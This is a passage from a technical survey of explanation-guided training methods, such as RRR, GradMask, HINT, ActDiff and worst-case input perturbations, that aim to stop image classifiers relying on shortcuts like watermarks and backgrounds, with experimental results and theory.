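The most informative test of RBR used photographs of horses and dogs from the PASCAL VOC collection, where many of the horses can be identified by a source tag in the corner. Shao and colleagues marked the tag region and scrambled parts of the test pictures. With the marked region scrambled, accuracy was 71% for the uncorrected network, 81% for RRR and 84% for RBR, so the two corrected networks had learned to use more of the rest of the picture. With everything except the marked region scrambled, accuracy was 74%, 65% and 76%. Shao and colleagues count this as a success for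 RBR because its accuracy was higher without the tag (84%) than with only the tag (76%). But the RBR network could still classify from the marked region as well as the uncorrected one could, so it had learned to recognize the animal while still using the tag. RRR reduced the reliance on the tag more.

On photographs of diseased leaves, RBR did better than RRR on both tests. RBR raised accuracy on images with scrambled backgrounds from 50% to 62% and lowered accuracy on the background alone from 70% to 51%, which is about chance. Accuracy with RRR was 54% on both.

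### The contrast between two classes

GradMask, from Simpson, Dutil and colleagues (2019), in *GradMask*, stays with input gradients but changes which output it differentiates. It is meant for medical scans in which someone has outlined the lesion, and it marks everything outside the outline. With $\hat y_1$ as the output for "diseased" and $\hat y_0$ for "healthy", the penalty on a scan is

$$\left\lVert\, m\cdot\frac{\partial\,|\hat y_1-\hat y_0|}{\partial x}\,\right\rVert_2$$

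The reasoning is that a feature which raises both outputs equally doesn't affect the diagnosis, so the penalty should ignore it. The contrast has another advantage if the outputs are raw scores. In the logistic example, the difference between the two scores is the weighted sum itself, so its gradient on the marked feature is 2 at every input, whether the model is undecided or confident. RRR's gradient vanishes when the model is undecided.

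Simpson and colleagues tested the method on training sets of 64 or 128 images, averaging over 20 runs. Test AUC rose from 0.809 to 0.836 on liver scans, from 0.776 to 0.783 on pancreas tumours and from 0.864 to 0.877 on heart scans, but fell from 0.826 to 0.798 on brain tumours. Each change is smaller than, or close to, the spread between runs. The experiments measured general overfitting, with no known shortcut to remove, so they provide little evidence about whether the method reduces reliance on shortcuts.

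### Rewarding attribution on relevant regions

A loss can push attribution towards the right region instead of penalising attribution to the wrong one. *Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) compares rankings to avoid having to choose a target size for the attribution. Its method, HINT (human importance-aware network tuning), trains models that answer questions about pictures. Such models often guess from the question alone, for instance answering "yellow" whenever someone asks about the colour of bananas.

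The human data came from an earlier study in which people saw a blurred picture and sharpened parts of it until they could answer. These maps covered about 6% of the training data. The model divides each picture into regions, and HINT computes each region's importance $\alpha_r$ as the summed gradient of the correct answer's score with respect to that region's features. It then looks for pairs that the model and the people rank in opposite orders, and adds up the differences:

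$$\sum_{(r',r)\in\mathcal S}\lvert\alpha_{r'}-\alpha_r\rvert$$

Suppose people found the bananas more useful than the fruit stand, but the model's importances are 0.2 for the bananas and 0.5 for the stand. The pair adds the difference, 0.3, to the loss. Once the bananas have a higher importance than the stand, the pair adds nothing, whatever the two values are. Like RRR, HINT requires computing gradients of gradients.

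HINT raised accuracy from 39.5% to 46.7% on VQA-CP, a test set where the common answers differ from those in training. It also raised accuracy slightly on the ordinary test set, from 62.9% to 63.4%. When Selvaraju and colleagues applied the same ranking loss to the model's attention weights instead, accuracy on VQA-CP did not improve (39.4%). The attention weights were a poor guide to the model's behaviour. Their rank correlation with the effect of hiding each region was 0.10, compared with 0.48 for the gradients.

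Most of HINT's gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose from 45% to 67%. Accuracy on counting questions fell slightly. An earlier method that uses no human maps, and only discourages the model from guessing answers from the question alone, had reached 65% on yes/no questions. The human maps may therefore account for less of HINT's overall gain than it seems, although HINT did much better than that method on open-ended questions (46% against 35%).

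Boxes are cheaper to draw than outlines. Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, compared four losses that use boxes around objects. Their own, the Energy loss, maximises the share of positive attribution $A^+$ that falls inside the box:

$$L_{\text{exp}} = -\,\frac{\sum_{d} b_d\,A^+_d}{\sum_{d} A^+_d}$$

where $b_d$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. Because the shares add up to one, rewarding the inside is the same as penalising the outside. The loss doesn't specify where in the box the attribution should fall, so the network can concentrate on the bird and ignore the water around it. A competing loss, the L1 loss, pushes the network to fill the whole box evenly, background included.

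On two large photograph collections, the Energy loss gave the best trade-off between classification accuracy and the share of attribution in the box, as expected, since it trains on that share. The L1 loss did best on the overlap between heat map and box. Guidance usually lowered accuracy somewhat on ordinary test pictures, where the background remains useful evidence.

A better test is Waterbirds-100, a version of Waterbirds in which the background matches the bird in every training picture. With boxes on a random 1% of the training set, worst-group accuracy rose from 43.4% to 56.1% with the Energy loss and to 51.1% with the L1 loss. The task has two classes, so even the better result is not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Rao and colleagues also reversed the task, so that the network had to identify the background and the bird was marked as irrelevant, and worst-group accuracy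 rose from 56.6% to 62.8%. Gains on both tasks suggest that the boxes steered the network rather than just favouring whichever feature was easier to learn.

They reduced the computation in two ways. For pictures with several objects, they penalised the attribution for only one randomly chosen class at each step. They also computed attributions at a middle layer instead of at the pixels, which made training 1.7 times as fast and improved the pixel-level heat maps almost as much.

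### Six methods on the same decoys

Friedrich and colleagues ran five of these methods on the Decoy MNIST digits and their clothing counterpart, Decoy Fashion-MNIST. They also ran a sixth method, counterexamples, which needs no explanation penalty and instead adds copies of the training pictures with the marked pixels randomised. Their version of HINT drops the original's ranking and penalises the squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and a mask of the relevant pixels.

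| Method | Explainer in the penalty | Digits, test accuracy (%) | Clothing, test accuracy (%) | Training time on digits (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | none | 78.9 | 58.3 | 96 |
| RRR | input gradients | 98.8 | 89.4 | 492 |
| RRR-G | Grad-CAM | 97.4 | 78.6 | 291 |
| RBR | influence functions | 99.1 | 87.6 | 1,009 |
| CDEP | contextual decomposition | 97.1 | 76.7 | 451 |
| HINT, squared error | Grad-CAM | 96.6 | 58.2 | 286 |
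| Counterexamples | none | 98.9 | 87.7 | 178 |
| Trained without swatches | none | 98.8 | 89.1 | – |

On the digits, every method comes within about two points of a network trained without swatches. On the clothing, RRR recovers all of the accuracy lost to the swatches, RBR and counterexamples recover nearly all of it, RRR-G and CDEP recover about two thirds, and HINT recovers none. RRR-G and CDEP also fit the training images less well (about 90%, against 98.7% for RRR), so part of their shortfall probably comes from the penalty interfering with learning in general.

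HINT gained 21 points on the clothing when the masks covered only half of the relevant region, so its failure with full masks may be due to tuning. CDEP improved almost as much on the digits when the masks marked arbitrary spots, which casts doubt on whether the masks were responsible for its gain.

### Overfitting to one explainer

The same experiments show how far a correction carries over from one explainer to another. The next table gives the wrong-reason score, in percent, so lower is better. (Friedrich and colleagues abbreviate input gradients as "IG", which elsewhere usually stands for integrated gradients.)

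| Method | Digits: input gradients | Digits: Grad-CAM | Digits: LIME | Clothing: input gradients | Clothing: Grad-CAM | Clothing: LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 23.1 | 38.7 | 59.8 | 25.0 | 34.8 | 57.6 |
| RRR | 0.0 | 13.3 | 32.1 | 0.0 | 24.2 | 27.4 |
| RRR-G | 11.9 | 1.5 | 33.3 | 2.1 | 4.6 | 38.1 |
| RBR | 2.0 | 15.2 | 37.7 | 6.0 | 16.0 | 34.9 |
| CDEP | 15.0 | 27.8 | 37.9 | 15.9 | 39.1 | 40.2 |
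| HINT, squared error | 11.9 | 46.8 | 53.8 | 29.4 | 27.8 | 51.4 |
| Counterexamples | 7.3 | 14.7 | 36.9 | 8.1 | 24.4 | 31.1 |

RRR reduces the score to zero under input gradients, the explainer it trains on, but the LIME score is still 32.1 on the digits and 27.4 on the clothing. RRR-G reduces the Grad-CAM score almost to zero, with LIME scores of 33.3 and 38.1. A developer who checked an RRR model only with input gradients would conclude that the swatch no longer had any influence, even though LIME still attributes influence to it.

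LIME is probably the less accurate of the two here. Training on counterexamples doesn't use an explainer, so the network can't overfit to one, and it restores full accuracy on the digits. Yet its LIME score is 36.9, slightly worse than RRR's. This suggests that LIME assigns some importance to the corners even when the swatch hardly affects predictions. The comparison doesn't include the LIME score of a network trained without swatches, which would confirm or rule this out.

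The score can also worsen when accuracy improves. On the digits, HINT raised accuracy from 78.9% to 96.6%, but its Grad-CAM score worsened from 38.7 to 46.8. In one sample picture, the Grad-CAM map of the uncorrected network highlights nothing on the swatch, although the network's test accuracy shows that it relies on swatches.

### Training on several explainers at once

If each penalty mainly corrects explanations from the method it is built on, an obvious remedy is to combine several. In *One Explanation Does Not Fit XIL*, a paper on explanatory interactive learning (XIL), Friedrich, Steinmann and Kersting (2023) added the penalties together, each with its own strength $\lambda_i$. They also scored the networks with integrated gradients, which none of the penalties uses.

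Combining RRR with RRR-G on the digits gave wrong-reason scores of 0.0 under input gradients, 3.1 under Grad-CAM and 2.2 under integrated gradients. The Grad-CAM score had been 13.3 with RRR alone, and the integrated gradients score had been 21.0 with RRR-G alone. Adding RBR as a third penalty changed little. LIME scores stayed high even with all three penalties, at 27.9 on the digits and 25.6 on the clothing.

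Accuracy didn't improve. With all three penalties, it was 98.3% on the digits and 88.4% on the clothing, slightly below RRR alone on both, and each explainer added computation to training. Some combinations did worse than either method alone. RRR with HINT scored 94.4% on the digits, compared with 98.8% for RRR and 96.6% for HINT. The combined penalties produced cleaner heat maps, but the results don't show that the network relied less on the swatch. These datasets could hardly have shown such an improvement, because RRR alone had already matched a network trained without swatches.

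## Models that satisfy the penalty and still use the shortcut

An explanation penalty acts on attributions, so training can lower the attribution on a marked feature without removing the model's dependence on it, even if no one intends this. If two models have equally low penalties, the one that uses the shortcut will tend to have the lower total loss.

### A marked feature with zero slope

Suppose a marked feature $b$ is a yes/no entry in a table, such as asthma, stored as 0 or 1. Suppose also that the model's score contains the term

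$$f(b) = 3b^2 - 2b^3$$

The asthma term in the model's score is $f(b)=3b^2-2b^3$, where $b$ is 1 if the asthma entry is "yes" and 0 if it is "no". Changing the entry from "no" to "yes" raises the score by 1, but the slope of $f$, $6b(1-b)$, is zero at both values. RRR computes gradients only at the training examples, where $b$ is always 0 or 1, so this term adds nothing to the penalty at any $\lambda_1$. Multiplying the term by ten would let asthma dominate the prediction without increasing the penalty. RRR takes gradients of log probabilities, but the chain rule still multiplies this term's contribution by the zero slope.

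The output rises only between $b = 0$ and $b = 1$, where there are no patients, so gradients at the data points miss the rise. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 0 cover that interval and give $b$ an attribution of exactly 1. Smoothing the model also helps, because it limits how much the output can rise between two points where the gradient is zero.

An ordinary network can do the same as the cubic with two hidden units. The function $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b-0.25) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(b-0.75)$ is flat up to 0.25, rises to 1 at 0.75 and is flat again after that. Features with few possible values are the most vulnerable to this problem. Training doesn't always produce such a solution, though. The swatches in Decoy MNIST have only ten shades in training, and RRR still restored the test accuracy. In general, a model's behaviour on the data does not determine its gradient explanations, so Ghitu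 and colleagues consider the gradient at a single point a poor training signal.

### Leakage through the permitted region

Penalties on Grad-CAM maps rely on each cell of the feature map describing the part of the picture underneath it. But every convolutional layer mixes neighbouring cells, so after many layers a single cell depends on most of the picture. A network can therefore carry information about the water into the cells over the bird. The heat map then highlights only the bird, and the penalty is low.

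Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues (2023), in *Masking Strategies for Background Bias Removal in Computer Vision Models*, compared two ways of deleting the background. Early masking blanks the background pixels before the network processes the picture. Late masking lets the network process the whole picture and then blanks the background cells of the last feature map. The team trained networks to recognise 200 bird species from ordinary photographs and tested them on Waterbirds pictures. A separate network, trained on outlines drawn by people, supplied the masks for both training and testing.

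With all layers trained, a convolutional network (ConvNeXt) scored 76.2% without masking, 78.4% with late masking and 87.0% with early masking. A vision transformer scored 68.4%, 74.8% and 88.8%. Late masking hides every background cell from the final classifier, so the gaps between late and early masking, about 9 and 14 points, roughly indicate how much the background lowered scores by influencing the bird's own cells.

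Training seems to make the leak worse in the convolutional network. When the researchers froze the pretrained layers and trained only the classifier on top, late masking reached 78.0%, nearly the same as the 80.1% for early masking. Training all the layers added 7 points with early masking but only half a point with late masking. This is probably because background information helps predict the training labels, so training moves it to where the classifier can still use it. In the transformer, where any patch can draw on any other from the first layer, late masking gave no benefit even with frozen layers.

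A classifier trained only on cut-out birds was still affected by the background when tested on pictures that included it. The frozen ConvNeXt trained on masked pictures scored 80.1% on masked test pictures but 67.2% on unmasked ones, barely more than the 66.0% of a classifier always trained with backgrounds.

*Two-stage Vision Transformers and Hard Masking offer Robust Object Representations* (Aniraj, Dantas and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, describes a second way that background information leaks through. Many networks weight regions by a soft mask, with values between 0 and 1, so a little of the background always gets through. In the group's model, iFAM, one transformer chooses regions and a second classifies from those regions alone, with all attention to and from the other patches set to zero. When the group used true outlines instead of learned regions, worst-group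 accuracy on Waterbirds was 97.2% with early masking and 84.0% with late masking.

This guarantee covers only the second transformer. The first, which selects the region, still processes the whole image, and earlier work showed that such a selector can encode the answer in the shape of the region it picks. iFAM adds training terms that favour coherent object parts, which should make this encoding harder.

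### Shortcuts that overlap the object

Even a perfect mask over the background leaves any shortcut that lies on the object, such as the colour of a digit. A scanner's contrast setting is another example. It changes the lungs in a chest X-ray as much as the margins, so the network can still detect it from the lungs when the margins are masked.

Some of these shortcuts are also invisible to annotators. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (Achara, Puvol-Antón and Hammers, 2025) points out that models can predict a patient's sex from chest X-rays or brain scans in which people can't see it. An annotator then has nothing to outline, and inspecting heat maps one at a time is unlikely to help.

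### Attributions that follow salience

Conversely, a region can get a high attribution when the model hasn't learned to use it as a shortcut. In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) trained networks to tell cats from dogs on three versions of the same 9,600 photographs. In the first, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dog pictures and 20% of the cat pictures. In the second, it appeared on half of each, so it carried no information about the class, and in the third it never appeared. The networks trained on the first version learned the shortcut. Their AUC was 0.92 on test pictures with the same watermark pattern and 0.79 when the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs.

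The researchers then divided the average attribution in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. With five explainers, including integrated gradients, this ratio was around 2 for pictures with the watermark and around 1 for the same pictures without it, whichever version the network had trained on. The watermark's presence in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, while whether it had been a shortcut or noise in training explained only 2% to 3%.

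A plain edge-detection filter, which does not use the network at all, gave a similar pattern, and so did the raw brightness of the pixels. When Clark and colleagues stored the same pictures with dark pixels as high numbers and bright pixels as low ones, some explainers, including integrated gradients for the networks trained with watermarks, gave the watermark *less* attribution than the same area had without it. That makes sense for integrated gradients, because a zero baseline favours pixels stored as high numbers.

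Some of this attribution may be accurate. The networks trained without watermarks did slightly worse on pictures with one, so the watermark did affect them. A network trained on uninformative watermarks may also have to process those pixels to cancel them out. The attribution could then describe the computation accurately and still be useless for detecting a shortcut. This is a problem for an explanation penalty, which would penalize attribution to a bright, harmless watermark but might barely penalize attribution to a dim, harmful one.

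Hinns and Martens (2025), in *Aggregating Local Saliency Maps for Semi-Global Explainable Image Classification*, got a more encouraging result by averaging attributions over many pictures. They put watermarks on a varying share of the zebras in a horse-and-zebra dataset and ranked twelve named segments, such as eyes, mane and watermark, by mean attribution. They used the same test pictures for every network, so any change in rank came from training. The watermark rose clearly in the ranking once 15% of the training zebras had one, while accuracy on clean test pictures stayed close to accuracy on watermarked ones until the share passed 25%. So attributions do respond to what a network has learned, but noticing this requires another network for comparison and someone who thought to include the watermark as a segment.

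### ActDiff and the chest X-ray experiments

*Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (Viviano, Simpson and colleagues, 2019) questions whether a method that makes a model generalise better also moves its attributions towards the right region, as it should if attributions track what the model depends on. Viviano, Simpson and colleagues initially believed that it would.

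They tested RRR, GradMask and a method of their own called ActDiff (activation difference), which doesn't use an explainer. For each training picture $x$, ActDiff makes a copy $x_{\text{masked}}$ in which the pixels outside the relevant region are in random order, with a fresh shuffle each time. It then adds to the loss

$$\lambda\,\lVert o(x_{\text{masked}}) - o(x)\rVert_2$$

where $o$ is the network's internal representation close to its output. Shuffling destroys any pattern in the background but keeps its overall brightness. If the network represents both pictures identically, the arrangement of the background can't affect the prediction. An adversarial variant trains a second network to tell the two representations apart and trains the first to prevent it. As a control, the team also trained networks on the shuffled copies alone and tested them on whole pictures.

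All the networks were ResNet-18s, a standard convolutional design with 18 layers, and the team trained each final model from ten random starting points. There were three datasets, all with a correlation in training that reversed at test time:

- In the synthetic set, the task was to tell one cross from two, and a small box sat in the bottom left or bottom right corner depending on the class. There were 500 training pictures.
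- In the heart set, the task was to detect an enlarged heart. In training, 90% of the sick patients came from one hospital collection and 10% from another. The mask was a circle that excluded the edges of the X-ray, where the two collections visibly differ.
- In the pneumonia set, 90% of the sick patients in training had X-rays taken from one direction (front to back or back to front). The masks were boxes that marked the signs of pneumonia.

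On the synthetic set, the results were as expected. The uncorrected network relied entirely on the box and had an AUC near 0, meaning it ranked the test pictures almost exactly backwards. ActDiff, the adversarial variant and the control all learned to count crosses. RRR and GradMask trained unstably and never reached the best scores, but they stopped the network from relying on the box. Networks with better attributions generalised better.

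The X-ray results were different. "Overlap" in the table compares the mask with an equal number of pixels, those with the highest input gradients. It is the area the two share divided by their combined area, so 1 is a perfect match. The "no correlation" columns come from separate networks, trained and tested on data without the shortcut.

| Method | Heart: AUC, no correlation | Heart: AUC, reversed | Heart: overlap, reversed | Pneumonia: AUC, no correlation | Pneumonia: AUC, reversed | Pneumonia: overlap, reversed |
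|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.93 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.76 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Shuffled copies only | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.63 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.65 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| RRR | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

On the pneumonia set, ActDiff raised the AUC from 0.20 to 0.68 with no improvement in overlap. GradMask had the best overlap, but its AUC was 0.49, about chance. GradMask networks can detect pneumonia, since they reached an AUC of 0.75 when there was no shortcut. Their score at chance therefore suggests that the misleading cue from the X-ray's direction still affected predictions about as much as the evidence in the lungs did. GradMask's advantage in overlap also disappeared when the team measured it with occlusion (0.08,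 the same as with no correction), as one might expect when the penalty is based on a different explainer.

The authors suggest that ActDiff can work and still leave the maps looking wrong because a convolutional network applies the same filters everywhere, so a filter that learned its pattern inside the mask will also respond to similar patterns outside it. They also note that none of the methods removes a confounder inside the mask. The pneumonia set may contain such a confounder, since the average X-rays from the two directions differ in the lungs as well as in the shoulders and torso.

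RRR's 0.21 is weaker evidence than it looks, because its overlap hardly moved either and the penalty may have been too weak to have an effect. The search for $\lambda$ stopped at 10, while Ross and colleagues mostly used 1000 (the scales aren't strictly comparable). ActDiff's success also needs qualifying, because the team tuned every method on validation data with the correlation reversed, which requires knowing the shortcut. ActDiff also lowered the AUC where there was no shortcut, from 0.76 to 0.60 on pneumonia and from 0.93 to 0.63 on hearts.

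Viviano and colleagues note that their samples were small, the shifts between training and test data were large, and all the data except the crosses were medical. They ask for wider tests before anyone concludes that attribution and generalisation are unrelated. Overlaps on the pneumonia set are so low for every method that differences of 0.02 mean little. On hearts, the two methods that raised overlap most also beat the uncorrected network, although the shuffled copies did best with no gain in overlap. Still, the pneumonia network with the best-looking maps performs at chance.

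### Shortcuts that nobody knows about

Developers usually look at attributions because they don't know what the shortcut is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested attributions for this purpose in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They trained faulty networks that relied on a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background, and sound networks that relied on none of these. The tasks were estimating bone age from hand X-rays, grading knee X-rays and naming dog breeds.

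When the input contained the tag, the attributions highlighted it for both faulty and sound networks. The team scored how closely each input-gradient map resembled an ideal map with all the attribution on the tag. On the dog pictures, faulty networks averaged 0.71 and sound ones 0.76. On the hand X-rays, faulty networks scored higher, at 0.65 against 0.56. These results extend the salience problem to input gradients, which Clark and colleagues didn't test. None of the explainers reliably revealed the blur.

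Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, how strongly they would recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). For a faulty classifier, the median was 4 among people who saw only its predictions and 3 among people who also saw smoothed maps of its input gradients. The maps made people somewhat more cautious, but not enough to reject the classifier. The median was still 3 when people who saw the maps were told beforehand about the possible shortcuts. It fell to 2 only in the group that knew about the shortcuts and saw scores for named concepts, including the tag.

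Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that the explanations do contain the information but people can't see it. For each planted shortcut, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple computer-generated shapes. They then trained a classifier to tell from a single explanation which kind of network had produced it, and tested it on 60 networks not used in its training. With integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72% to 83% of the time on one dataset and at least 98% on the other. On the second dataset, it succeeded even with pictures that lacked the shortcut and belonged to an unrelated class, where the researchers could see no sign of the shortcut in the maps.

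This result shows that attributions can contain useful information about unknown shortcuts, but it is hard to use in practice. The classifier learned from 140 networks in which the researchers had planted faults, and a developer with one network and an unknown shortcut has no such collection.

### Changing the feature and measuring the prediction

The direct test of dependence is to change the marked feature, keep everything else the same and measure how much the prediction moves:

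$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_n \big\lvert f(x_n) - f(\tilde{x}_n)\big\rvert$$

Here $\tilde x_n$ is example $n$ with a new value for the marked feature. In the zero-slope example, flipping $b$ moves the score by 1 for every patient, so the test detects the model's reliance on $b$ even though the gradient is zero. The absolute value keeps increases for some examples from cancelling decreases for others. There are several ways to change the feature's value.

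Adebayo and colleagues tested which of their networks were faulty without relying on explanations. They took images without the tag that a network had not assigned to the tag's class, added the tag, and measured how many predictions switched to that class. They considered a network faulty if more than 85% switched, and sound if fewer than 10% switched for all the shortcuts.

The Backgrounds Challenge pastes objects onto backgrounds from other pictures, either of the same class or of a random class, and measures the difference in accuracy between the two. In the 2025 study of iFAM, the accuracy of a standard transformer (DINOv2) fell from 93.1% with same-class backgrounds to 87.1% with random ones, a gap of 6.0 points. iFAM's accuracy fell from 93.5% to 91.1%, a gap of 2.4 points. An advantage of swapping backgrounds is that the new background is real. The equivalent for tabular data is to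 shuffle a column's values among the patients.

In *Hide and Seek*, Tokas, Nair and colleagues (2026) automate removal tests for features that a person can name. A model that links pictures and text finds the patches that match a phrase such as "a person smiling", and the method measures their importance by covering them. To check the method, they added coloured blocks to a growing share of the training pictures, so that the classifiers relied less and less on real features. The average importance that the method assigned to real features tracked this decline on both datasets, with correlations of 0.82 and 0.85. Two older concept-based methods did not track it consistently.

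Removing a feature from an image means choosing what to put in its place. A black patch is conspicuous, so a network may react to it instead of to the missing feature. A blur keeps the average colour, which could be the shortcut. Hide and Seek tries seven fills, including noise and a change of hue, and keeps the one that best removes the concept according to the picture-and-text model. For anyone removing features by hand, a sensible precaution would be to try several fills and check that the results agree.

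A test can also miss dependence when the same cue appears twice. If a network responds to a hospital tag in either of two corners, deleting one tag doesn't change the output, so the tester has to remove both together. All of these tests also require the tester to have a particular cue in mind.

Hide and Seek can't handle features without a location, such as lighting, because there is nothing to cover. The tester has to alter the whole picture instead. Clark and colleagues did this in a second experiment, where half of the animal pictures were darker than normal in training and half of the vehicle pictures were brighter. The networks had an AUC of 0.97 on test pictures with the same brightness pattern. When brightness no longer depended on the class, the AUC dropped to 0.64.

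## Training for stability when marked features change

Changing a marked feature and measuring how much the prediction changes can be used to train a model as well as test it. Heo and colleagues train models to give the right answer however the marked features change within a set range. Ghitu and colleagues instead keep the gradient on the marked features small throughout such a range. Both address RRR's main weakness, which is that it controls the gradient only at the training examples.

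### Training on the worst change

Heo and colleagues add a second prediction loss to the usual one:

$$\min_\theta \sum_n\Big[\ell\big(f(x_n),y_n\big)+\alpha\max_{\lVert\xi\rVert_\infty\le r}\ell\big(f(x_n+m_n\odot\xi),\,y_n\big)\Big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the cross-entropy and $\xi$ is a change to the input. Multiplying $\xi$ by the mask restricts the change to marked features, each of which can move by at most $r$. The maximum selects the change that produces the highest loss, and $\alpha$ sets the weight of that loss in the objective. The objective doesn't use an explainer.

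The range $r$ has to be large enough for training to penalize terms like the asthma term $3b^2-2b^3$, which RRR cannot detect because its slope is zero at both 0 and 1. With $r=1$, the allowed changes include flipping the entry from 0 to 1, which moves the score by 1. With $r=0.1$, raising the entry from 0 to 0.1 moves the score by only 0.028, so training would barely penalize the term.

Finding the exact worst change in a deep network takes far too long, so Heo and colleagues try three approximations.

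**Random noise** replaces the maximum with the average loss over a few copies of the example that have noise on the marked features.

**Projected gradient descent** is a standard way to build adversarial examples. It repeatedly shifts the marked features in the direction that raises the loss and pulls them back whenever they leave the allowed range. Heo and colleagues use seven of these steps. The search can miss the worst change, so it tends to underestimate the worst loss.

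Training with **interval bounds** replaces each marked feature $x$ with the interval from $x-r$ to $x+r$ and computes an interval that must contain each layer's output. The loss combines the lowest possible score for the correct class with the highest possible scores for the others. In the logistic regression with weights (1, 2) and input (1, 1), setting $r=2$ lets the marked second feature range from −1 to 3, so the weighted sum ranges from −1 to 7. At −1, the correct class has a probability of 0.27 and the loss is 1.31. With weights (3, 0), the sum stays at 3 and the loss at 0.049.

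Interval bounds never underestimate the worst loss, but they can greatly overestimate it. For example, if a network subtracts a quantity between 0 and 1 from itself, the result is always 0, but interval arithmetic gives a range of −1 to 1 because it treats the two copies as independent. These errors grow from layer to layer, so Heo and colleagues recommend the method only for networks with fewer than four layers, although they also ran it on a somewhat deeper one.

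### Why zero gradients at the training points are not enough

Heo and colleagues support their approach with two theorems about a problem with two features, where the second is the shortcut. The model is a Gaussian process, a statistical method that fits a smooth function to data and has an explicit setting for the function's rate of variation, $\rho$.

Theorem 1 assumes that the gradient on the shortcut is exactly zero at every training example, which is the best RRR could achieve. Moving the shortcut by $\delta$ can still change the output elsewhere, by at least an amount proportional to $\rho\delta$. A gradient penalty at the training points therefore controls the function elsewhere only if $\rho$ is tiny, meaning that the model is very smooth. In a neural network, this usually means heavy weight decay. (One step of the proof is an approximation that holds only far from the training examples,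 so the theorem is closer to a scaling argument than to a strict bound.)

Theorem 2 gives an upper limit for a model trained to withstand changes:

$$\big|f(x_1,x_2+\delta)-f(x_1,x_2)\big|\le 2C\rho\,\delta_{\max}f_{\max}$$

$C$ is the largest distance, along the shortcut's axis, from any possible input to the nearest input where the model's loss is low. $\delta_{\max}$ is the corresponding distance to the nearest training example, and $f_{\max}$ is the largest output. If training achieves a low loss everywhere, $C$ is zero and so is the limit, however quickly the function varies. Smoothness still helps, but it is no longer the only way to limit the shortcut's effect. The theorem can't predict how well this works for a real network, because nobody knows $C$ in advance.

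In a small experiment, Heo and colleagues trained a three-layer network on two-dimensional points where only the horizontal position should matter, so the ideal boundary between the classes is vertical. With RRR and no weight decay, the boundary was vertical near the training points but curved overall. Strong weight decay straightened it. With interval bounds, the boundary was nearly vertical without any weight decay.

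### The problem with many marked features

Training on changed inputs has a weakness of its own, which Heo and colleagues demonstrate for random noise in their Proposition 1. Suppose $D$ marked features each equal the target $y$ exactly, while the single core feature equals $y$ plus a random error with variance $1/K$. Training a linear model with noise of variance 1 on the marked features gives

$$w_{\text{each marked}}=\frac{1}{D+K},\qquad w_{\text{core}}=\frac{K}{D+K}$$

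With $K=10$ and one marked feature, the core feature gets 10/11 of the weight, about 0.91. With 90 marked features, each gets only 0.01, but together they get 0.9, leaving 0.1 for the core feature. The model averages 90 noisy copies of the shortcut, so the noise mostly cancels. The proof also leaves out the loss on unchanged examples, which would favour the shortcut even more.

With the same numbers, a search for the worst change can do better than independent noise. The noise typically moves this model's prediction by about 0.09, but shifting all 90 marked features up by 1 moves it by 0.9, and a good search would find that shift. But in a deep network with hundreds of marked pixels, the search may fail, so Heo and colleagues also combine their methods with RRR.

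### Results on decoys, leaves and photographs

Heo and colleagues tested these methods on their harder version of Decoy MNIST, where the decoy fills half the picture, and on photographs of healthy and diseased leaves with the background marked. In both cases, worst-group accuracy is the lowest accuracy on any class. To test the leaf models, they replaced the background with a uniform average colour.

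Their third test used photographs from Salient ImageNet, a dataset with masks for relevant and irrelevant regions. In *Core Risk Minimization using Salient ImageNet*, Singla, Moayeri and Feizi (2022) expanded the dataset to over a million masks without asking anyone to outline objects. For each of 1,000 classes, they took the five internal network units that best predicted the class. Crowd workers judged whether each unit responded to the object (core) or to something else in the picture (spurious), and the units' activation maps served as masks. The workers classed 4,370 of the 5,000 units as core and 630 as spurious.

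Singla and colleagues also introduced the measure for this dataset, relative core sensitivity (RCS). Let $A_c$ be the accuracy with noise outside the core region, $A_s$ the accuracy with noise on it, and $\bar a$ their average. Then

$$\mathrm{RCS}=\frac{A_c-A_s}{2\min(\bar a,\,1-\bar a)}$$

The denominator is the largest possible gap for a given average accuracy, so a model doesn't score badly just because it withstands noise everywhere. For example, accuracies of 52% and 12% have a gap of 40 points and an average of 32%. The largest possible gap for that average is 64 points, so the RCS is about 0.62. The tables here give RCS as a percentage.

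| Training method | Decoy: average (%) | Decoy: worst group (%) | Leaves: average (%) | Leaves: worst group (%) | Salient ImageNet: accuracy (%) | Salient ImageNet: RCS (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 15.1 | 10.5 | 71.3 | 54.8 | 96.4 | 47.9 |
| RRR | 72.5 | 46.2 | 72.4 | 68.2 | 88.3 | 52.5 |
| Random noise | 29.5 | 19.5 | 76.3 | 64.5 | – | – |
| Projected descent | 67.6 | 51.4 | 79.8 | 78.5 | 93.8 | 58.7 |
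| Interval bounds | 68.1 | 47.6 | 76.6 | 73.8 | – | – |
| Projected descent + RRR | 96.9 | 95.8 | 79.4 | 76.7 | 94.6 | 65.0 |
| Interval bounds + RRR | 96.9 | 95.0 | 81.7 | 80.1 | – | – |

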